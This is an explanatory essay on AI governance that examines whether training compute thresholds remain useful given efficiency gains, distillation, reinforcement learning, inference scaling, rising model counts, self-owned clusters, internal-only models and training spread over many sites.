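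Suppose a new capability would take 10^28 operations with today's methods. One developer has enough compute for 10^27 operations and another for 10^25, and neither amount grows. If the compute required halves every 4.5 months, the large developer gets the capability after 15 months and the small one after 45. By then the large developer has had two and a half years to use the same efficiency gains to develop something better.

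This strengthens the case for examining the largest developers' models first, even though efficiency keeps improving. Pilz and colleagues say that such oversight works "at least for a time". The rest of society can use the interval to prepare, for instance by using the leading models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but the interval ends at once if a developer publishes its model's weights. This oversight helps less against dangers that favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons, because a better model may not help the defender enough.

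The interval seems to be short. According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is less than the arithmetic would lead one to expect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with a 6.3-fold annual gain in efficiency, each developer's effective compute grows about 32-fold a year:

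time to make up a tenfold gap: 12 × log(10) ÷ log(32) ≈ 8 months

gap that corresponds to a four-month lag: 32^(4 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.2-fold

Developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be about eight months behind, but open models have kept up as if their developers had about a third of the leaders' compute. Perhaps these developers have more compute than outsiders think, or their models do better on tests than in real work. The developers may also be learning from the leaders' models.

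### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a strong model's answers to large numbers of questions, so the weaker model does not have to learn the methods from scratch. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute.

DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, using models from Alibaba's Qwen family as students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition for school students, and a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent. A student with 1.5 billion weights managed only 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training. By the six-operations rule, training the 32-billion student on that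 much text takes:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

The student's own main training had already taken roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, judging by the compute for a larger model in the same family. Distillation added about 0.02 per cent to that total but supplied most of the student's skill at competition mathematics. A regulator looking at the operation count would not notice the change. The count also normally leaves out the compute that went into the teacher.

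Epoch AI doubts that distillation can close a tenfold gap in compute. The savings vary widely between tests, small student models lose much of the teacher model's knowledge, and students often do worse outside the subjects their developers chose. The evidence weakly suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad abilities severalfold, which would be enough to explain why open models lag by four months rather than eight.

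Distillation weakens the first premise less than it seems to, because someone has to train the teacher before anyone can copy it. A threshold would still catch the first model with a new ability, but it would miss the copies, which could arrive within months. The company hosting the teacher is best placed to prevent copying, since it can monitor its customers' requests or keep the model to itself. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its models' outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens, 25 times what the example above requires.

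### Reinforcement learning after the main training

Developers used to spend nearly all of a model's training compute on teaching it to predict text. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, they have put much more into the reinforcement learning that follows. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, software or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Models trained this way, known as reasoning models, work through a problem at length before answering.

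Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stage of training and applied it to a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65. The frontier normally takes about a year to advance that far, but OpenAI released the two models less than six months apart.

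xAI's Grok 4 is a case of the opposite kind. It is the largest training run that Epoch AI lists among its key findings, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4. That puts it at around 10^26, so nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence which side of the American threshold it is on.

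Reinforcement learning still uses operations, and a law can include them in its total, as California's does. But the total is harder for outsiders to estimate. If a developer keeps one in eight of the tokens its model generates, each token used for learning takes 22 operations per weight, two for each of the eight tokens generated and six for the training. Applying the rule of six to only the text the model learned from would capture about 27% of the true total. A law also has to make clear whether generating the discarded text counts as training.

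### More compute at the time of use

A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem if its user pays for more inference, which lets it think for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. Training compute thresholds do not include the operations used for inference. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^18 to write 10 million.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that if AI progress comes to depend more on inference than on larger training runs, a training threshold will be a less reliable guide to what a system can do. Other effects depend on how the developer uses the extra compute. If customers have to pay for it with every answer, the strongest abilities will be expensive to use, and stolen or published weights will be less useful to anyone without a large cluster.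 But a company can also use the compute internally, having a model think for a long time and then training the next model on the results. The abilities then become cheap to use, and the public may know little about how fast the company is advancing.

Barnett sees a possible safeguard in the first case. If a model becomes dangerous only with very large amounts of inference, users may need the same clusters that inspectors already monitor. This safeguard, like the caps on use that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, would do little against a harm that needs only one good answer. A single server with eight H100s, running many attempts in parallel at 10 per cent of peak, could produce the 10 million tokens in about 42 minutes.

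The cost of inference is falling as well. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. It also reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So an ability that only rich customers can afford today may soon be widely affordable, without anyone training a new model.

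### Is a threshold still worth having?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, thought the 2023 thresholds were likely to fail. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion weights, which did worse than a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights released the following year. She also objected that governments had not justified the numbers they chose.

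The Falcon example is slightly weaker than it sounds, because model size is not compute. Falcon learned from 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama from about 15 trillion:

Falcon: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations

The better model was 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute. A fivefold difference is still large for models released seven months apart.

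Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more modest use of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is a crude measure of risk and should not determine which safety measures a developer must take. They wanted to use it as a first filter, to identify the models that deserve a closer look and exempt the rest. No other measure combines the advantages compute has for this purpose. A developer can calculate it before training begins, an outsider can check it to some extent, and it rises with the developer's budget, so small companies rarely exceed the threshold.

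Hooker is right about thresholds used alone, but Heim and Koessler defend them as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Such a filter can pick out some harmless models, since the examination will clear them, but missing a dangerous one is much worse. The clearest warning so far that this could happen is DeepSeek's R1, which came close to o1 on some tests within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, below even the European threshold of 10^25, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. But o1 had those abilities first. A filter set at 10^25 would probably have picked out o1, and officials who had examined it would have known roughly what to expect from its imitators.

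Hooker suggested replacing fixed numbers with thresholds that move with the field, such as a set percentile of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures of risk. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's attention on the newest capabilities. But it rises as developers train larger models, so a model that was dangerous enough to examine in 2026 could be exempt in 2028 without having become any safer. A single threshold cannot both rise to catch new capabilities and fall to catch copies of old ones. Regulators could use compute to catch new capabilities and direct tests of capability to catch the copies, which is roughly how the EU's power to designate smaller models works.

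### How many models a threshold catches

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 published models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It gave numerical estimates above 10^26 for only two, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. It could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded 10^25.

There is no full public count for late 2026, so the best figures are forecasts. The median projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) imply about 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026 and 24 above 10^26 (90 per cent range 12 to 38). By the end of 2028, the figures are 165 and 81 respectively. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its scenarios range from 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment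 and on how many companies compete near the frontier. For 2030, the range is 61 to 528.

A regulator could examine 24 models closely with a moderate staff. Several hundred would require a much larger agency or lighter checks, and most of them would be far behind the frontier by then. The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI's projection treats DeepSeek's R1 and its base model as one, although reinforcement learning gave R1 abilities that the base model lacked.

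The present count is uncertain because outsiders know so little. Where developers had published too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from test scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold. These estimates also are not evidence that capability follows compute, because they assume it.

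Epoch AI gave no training compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A legal duty to report would replace guesswork with the developers' own records, as long as they told the truth.

### Developers that own their clusters

The second premise, that large training is visible, is true of buildings. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked on one job at 40 per cent of peak:

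10^26 ÷ (1.5 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 167,000 seconds ≈ 46 hours

Officials could have years of warning about the site but less than two days to notice a training run that crosses the American reporting threshold. At that speed, the owner could complete almost 190 reportable runs a year. A run at today's frontier would take longer.

Cloud providers' identity checks do not cover developers that train on their own or a parent company's chips, such as xAI (now part of SpaceX), Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. These include Google and Meta, as well as the main cloud providers for OpenAI and Anthropic.

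Little is publicly known about how these owners use their chips. Google divides its fleet between its own laboratory, products such as search and advertising, and cloud customers, and Epoch AI says it is quite unclear how the large cloud and internet companies prioritize these uses. An outside observer could not tell from a change in Google's electricity consumption whether it was training a new Gemini model or recommending videos. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly considered investing in their own hardware, which would let them do some training without an outside cloud provider that could observe it. For clusters like these, governments need direct reports from the owner, supported by audits or by something like Shavit's chip inspections.

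### Models used only inside a company

A model can be important long before the public hears of it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Epoch AI counts only models that developers have made public, so its counts always lag behind training and omit any model a company keeps private.

Companies may have commercial incentives to keep their strongest models private. Doing so makes it harder for competitors to distil the models, and a company can use them to speed up its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the research advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

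Rules that start at release do not cover models that a company keeps for internal use. President Trump's voluntary review, for example, takes place before a company gives a model to outside partners, so a model that is never shared is never reviewed. A duty to report during training does cover these models, because training takes the same number of operations whether or not the developer sells the result. This is one of the strongest reasons to keep a compute threshold.

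Knowing about the model early is important because, as Sastry and colleagues argued, a finished model is much harder to control than its training. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If a government ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, the company might be unable to prove that no copy remained, especially to a rival country.

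### Training spread over many sites

Developers have traditionally kept a training run in one place, but better methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and communicate less. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to spread training across sites, since it is hard to find enough electricity for a single very large one. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023.

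Rules that define a cluster by its location, or exempt every site below a certain size, are poorly suited to distributed training. Barnett worries most about a run spread over many small, unmonitored clusters, each within its permitted limit. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for signs of such a run. These measures become more intrusive as they extend to smaller machines. Barnett considers advances in distributed training difficult to reverse because researchers cannot take back a published method.

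Spreading a training run across sites does not reduce the computing it needs, and slower communication usually adds chip-hours. Someone still has to buy or rent thousands of chips and pay for their electricity. Records of chip sales and ownership would therefore remain useful even if no single site looked unusual. They would have to cover smaller buyers than they do now, and the minimum size for inclusion would have to fall as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a dangerous model required.
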